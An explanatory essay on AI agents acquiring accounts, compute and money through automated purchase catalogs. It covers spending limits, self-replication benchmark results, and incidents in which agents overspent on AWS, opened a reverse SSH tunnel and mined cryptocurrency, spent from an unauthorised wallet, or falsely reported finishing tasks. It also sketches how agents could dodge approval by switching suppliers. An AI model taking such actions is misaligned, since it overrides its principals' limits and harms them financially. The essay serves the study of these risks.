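Automatic accounts and payments remove steps that used to make an agent wait for a person. When the agent reached a sign-up form or a request for a card number, the person could ask why it needed the service. With Stripe Projects, the person can complete those steps before the agent starts, when nobody yet knows what it will buy.

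One acquisition can lead to another. Stripe's catalog includes AgentMail, an email service, and AgentPhone, a communications service. Many companies verify new customers by sending a code to an email address or phone number. An agent that could receive these codes might also open accounts at companies outside the catalog.

Catalogs could also increase forbidden acquisition by giving an agent more suppliers to try after a refusal. If one supplier requires the organiser's approval, her agent can search for another that doesn't, such as an x402 seller, which needs only a signature from a wallet with enough money in it.

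The argument is much weaker for agents with general-purpose tools. A coding agent with a terminal, an Internet connection and a company card can already use almost any service that takes orders online. A reviewer can learn little about what it might acquire from its fixed list of three items, and a catalog mainly saves it time. A catalog makes a bigger difference to an agent that could previously only read a calendar and send email.

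### Restrictions and records

An organisation doesn't have to give its agents an open catalog. It can use a private registry and block connections to everything else, as described earlier, so the reviewer again has a bounded list to check. However, somebody has to keep reviewing entries, and an individual user is unlikely to run a registry.

Purchases also leave records. Stripe's program can list every service in a project and show monthly spending by provider, and the accounts belong to an identified user, so the organiser can find out afterwards what her agent acquired and remove it. x402 payments also leave a public record, but it identifies a wallet, not a person. Records can limit how long a mistake lasts if somebody reads them. A user who checks only the spending report will miss any free services.

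A program's settings matter as much as the catalog. Stripe's program has one option that turns off prompts and makes a command fail if required information is missing. Another accepts confirmation prompts automatically. A developer could choose either for an agent that runs overnight.

A catalog might plausibly reduce forbidden acquisition, because an agent that can buy a cheap, legitimate service has less reason to take one without permission. But it could increase unforeseen purchases at the same time.

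### What a limit of $100 adds up to

Spending limits are the most concrete reply, but their protection depends on what they cover. Under Stripe's launch limit of $100 a month for each provider, the most an agent could spend in a month with n providers was:

maximum monthly spending = $100 × n

Stripe has no overall cap that would lower this total. Stripe's *projects billing*, the reference page for the relevant command, describes a "global" limit, which a user could easily mistake for a limit on all spending. Stripe's main documentation explains that this limit is only the default for each provider, and gives the example of three providers that can together charge $300 under a $100 limit.

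| Providers used | Maximum per month at $100 each |
|---|---|
| 3 | $300 |
| 49, the number when Banna announced per-provider limits | $4,900 |
| 66, the number in Stripe's current list | $6,600 |

The last two rows are upper bounds that an agent is unlikely to reach, because it would have to spend $100 with every company in the catalog. But the user's exposure can grow without any decision by the user. Stripe raised the maximum by $1,700 a month when it added 17 providers. The limit also resets each month, so an unnoticed $100 monthly subscription costs $1,200 a year.

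Stripe advises anyone who wants a total budget to choose limits for the individual providers that add up to it. Dividing $100 equally among 66 providers leaves about $1.52 each, which is probably too little to be useful. A better method is to set a very low default and raise it for a few chosen providers. With a default of $1 and limits of $30 for three providers, the maximum is:

(3 × $30) + (63 × $1) = $153

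The limits are separate partly because the payment tokens are separate. But Stripe shows users their spending across all providers, so it has at least some of the information needed for an overall cap.

Other systems have broader caps. FluxaPay offers a monthly limit for each agent that covers its x402 payments to all sellers. Once an agent reaches the limit, its next payment needs explicit approval. But a limit of zero turns the cap off, so someone who enters zero to forbid all spending would permit unlimited spending. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a hard limit for an organisation, but it covers only OpenAI's services, and spending can slightly exceed it because enforcement isn't instantaneous.

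Spending caps don't restrict free services. An agent could use free plans to acquire a database, a place to run programs and an email address.

### Whether models can get accounts, compute and money

AISI's *RepliBench* tests whether models have the abilities they would need to copy themselves across the Internet. One of these is obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power to run the copies. The benchmark has 20 task families. AISI gives the total number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

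In one task family, the model has to sign up for an Amazon Web Services account and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to produce a selfie and a matching fake identity document to pass a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check, the kind banks use to verify new customers. Other tasks include creating a bitcoin wallet and sending a payment. AISI used simulated versions of outside services where it could.

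AISI tested seven leading models in the first half of 2025. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine of the 20 when it faced only the hardest versions. These scores use a generous measure called pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

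A model with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt would therefore score about 50%. This score is a reasonable measure of danger if an agent can keep trying, but not of how reliably it would succeed the first time.

The models were good at using cloud companies' websites, choosing machines of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the KYC check completely, often because they tried to draw an identity card with simple graphics code. AISI expected this to improve because better image generators came out after the tests. Some scores may understate the models' abilities, because they occasionally recognised the simulation and refused to continue, or reported finishing tasks they hadn't attempted.

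These results suggest that purchase protocols could matter because they let an agent skip proving an identity, the step that every model failed. AISI concluded that models would struggle to use the traditional financial system without human help. With Stripe Projects, the agent doesn't have to prove an identity because Stripe vouches for its user, while x402 accepts a wallet's signature instead. In both cases, the agent still needs a source of money.

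AISI's trends report has later results for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. AISI warned that the tasks were simplified and judged models unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so today's models can probably do considerably more.

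In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published what it called the first demonstration of an AI system completing every step of self-replication. The model, Alibaba's Qwen, used hacking to do this, Сизов (2026) reports in *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень*, a Ukrainian article on compute as an obstacle for runaway agents. Сизов suggests that the need to find and pay for compute may now be what stops such agents from spreading. If so, a catalog that sells compute to anyone with a wallet could make it easier for them to spread. But the demonstration also shows that an agent able to break into computers may not have to buy compute.

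### The agent that tried to scan DN42

These tests measure what models can do when told to, but not whether an agent will acquire too many resources while doing an ordinary job. One agent did so in May 2026, as Lan Tian (2026) describes first-hand in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the techniques used to run the Internet's backbone. On 9 May, an account named JertLinc3522 introduced itself on the network as an AI agent whose user wanted it to join and build an index of it. The agent asked an administrator to register it, because its instructions prevented it from writing code in the shared repositories that DN42 uses for registration. The user's deadline was the following week, when the agent's key to Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire. Volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and ask its owner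 for permission.

InfoQ (2026) reports that the operator had given the agent full access to AWS. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post based on Lan Tian's account, the agent started five m8g.12xlarge machines and proposed to scan an entire block of addresses every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second. The operator shut it down within 24 hours. The bill was $6,531.30, or at least $272 for each hour that the agent ran.

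The machines could never have scanned the whole block, fd00::/8, which contains 2^120 addresses (about 1.3 × 10^36). Even at a billion addresses per second, more than the planned connection could carry, one scan would take about 4 × 10^19 years. RepliBench found that models could choose machines of a suitable size when a task required them, but this agent rented large machines for an impossible task.

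Scanning wasn't forbidden on DN42 either. Lan Tian explains that members often scan the network, but usually announce it first, let others opt out, and keep to a reasonable rate.

The word "bankrupted" in the title is probably an exaggeration, since the operator said AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of DN42 teased the agent and tried to trap it in pointless work, which may have added to the cost. One member doubted from the start that the message came from an agent.

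If the accounts are accurate, the acquisition was permitted but unforeseen. The operator had authorised the agent to use AWS without limiting the number or size of the machines. The case also supports the argument about human steps, because the agent could rent machines immediately with the key it had, but had to stop and ask for help when registration required permission.

According to InfoQ, cloud billing alerts arrive about a day after the spending, which would have been too late here. AWS has begun offering spending limits with options to stop new machines from starting, pause idle resources or pause whatever costs the most, but they are available to only a limited number of customers. A limit like Stripe's, of $100 per provider, would have prevented nearly all of the loss, so buying through a catalog with such a limit would have been safer than giving the agent an unrestricted key.

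### ROME and the cryptocurrency miner

A forbidden acquisition of resources may have occurred while a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was building ROME, a model for running agents. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's long technical paper, describes it in a short passage. The story attracted little attention until March 2026, when it was covered by outlets such as Axios, in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

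Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred over several runs and coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused the traffic.

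In the most serious case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that lets an outside machine send commands back in. The team also reports that an agent used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which slowed the training and raised its cost. No prompt included instructions to open a tunnel or mine cryptocurrency, and the tasks didn't require either.

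There are several reasons to be careful with this story:

- The passage gives no log extracts, no number of episodes and no amount mined, so outsiders can't check what happened.
- It isn't clear which model was responsible. The passage refers to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but it appears in a section on collecting training data. The team used several other models to produce that data, so one of them may have done the mining instead of ROME.
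- The motive is unknown. The team calls the actions "instrumental side effects", which could mean that the agent wanted money or computing power for some purpose, or only that the actions arose by accident during training.

A follow-up post on X, attributed to the Alibaba team, gave a more innocent explanation. According to the post, a model was investigating unusual processor use during a server security audit and simulated a miner to create a suspicious process to examine. The post said this happened in an isolated sandbox (a closed test environment) and affected nothing outside it, whereas the paper describes behaviour outside the intended sandbox and a tunnel to an external address. The post may concern only one of several episodes, but if it explains the mining, the agent misused processors without trying to earn anything.

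On this evidence, an agent probably used computing resources without authorisation. The evidence doesn't establish that ROME tried to enrich itself or escape, although the Axios headline suggests it did.

### Wallets, break-ins and a catalog purchase

A clearer case of forbidden acquisition involved an internal OpenAI research model. On 26 June 2026, the model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model first tried to get free tokens. When that failed, it spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real value. Because the model tried a legitimate route first, a catalog offering cheap test tokens might have prevented the theft.

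Agents can also acquire access by attacking systems, which doesn't require a catalog. OpenAI's models did this when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In the same month, AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of a cybersecurity test, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live Internet against real people or organisations. Unlike most incident reports, AISI's includes the total number of runs. But the rate comes from a hacking challenge and isn't an estimate of how often a shopping or coding agent would take something it shouldn't.

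The DN42 agent had an AWS key, and the ROME team's agent was already running on machines with graphics processors, so neither needed a catalog. These cases show that agents can acquire or use far more resources than anyone intended, but not that catalogs make this more common.

When Cloudflare launched its system with Stripe, it demonstrated an agent obtaining computing services through a catalog. The user asked for an app on a new domain, and the agent got one running, starting without a Cloudflare account, preconfigured skills or an MCP server. The main purchases were therefore planned. The demonstration shows that an agent can buy what it needs through a catalog, but not that a catalog leads it to acquire more than its principal expected.

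### A comparison that would isolate the effect

None of the experiments described earlier compares the same agents on the same tasks with and without a catalog, so they cannot isolate the catalog's effect. They measure whether agents choose well or resist attacks, not whether access to a catalog leads agents to acquire more than their principals expected.

Discovery and payment should vary separately, because either could cause the problem. That gives four groups, to which researchers could assign runs at random:

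| | A person approves each purchase | The agent buys automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tools | A | B |
| Searchable catalog | C | D |

The model, instructions, budget and tasks would be the same in all four. If each letter stands for the number of unplanned acquisitions per 100 tasks, the effect of the catalog is C − A when a person approves purchases and D − B when nobody does. The difference between those effects shows whether automatic buying makes a catalog riskier:

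(D − B) − (C − A)

Suppose, for example, that adding the catalog raised unplanned acquisitions from 1 to 2 per 100 tasks when a human had to approve purchases, and from 2 to 8 when the agent could buy automatically. Most of the increase from 1 to 8 would then come from combining search with automatic buying, so a company could keep the catalog and require approval.

Before each run, the principal would write down what they expected the agent to need. Anything else it acquired would count as unplanned. Reviewers who didn't know which group a run belonged to would then decide whether the instructions had permitted each unplanned acquisition. They should count purchases, free accounts, and services left running after the task, since a spending total would miss the last two.

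The fixed list has to be good enough for the tasks. Otherwise the agents in groups A and B might acquire few resources because they gave up early, and the catalog would look dangerous only because it was more useful. Some tasks should include an obstacle like the one OpenAI's model met, to test whether a catalog gives agents a legitimate way around it. The researchers should also run the experiment with and without a terminal and open Internet access. If the argument about general-purpose tools is right, the catalog will matter much less to agents that have those tools.

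If unplanned acquisitions happened in 1% of runs with a fixed list and 3% with a catalog, such an experiment would need about 760 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if it repeated a small set of tasks, because runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Simulated suppliers and play money would reduce the cost and prevent real harm, although a model that recognised the simulation might behave differently.

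A large company could run an experiment with real work by giving the catalog to randomly chosen teams first. It would have to check cloud bills and card statements as well as the catalog's records. Otherwise it would miss purchases agents made elsewhere, and overestimate the catalog's effect if agents had merely moved their buying into it.
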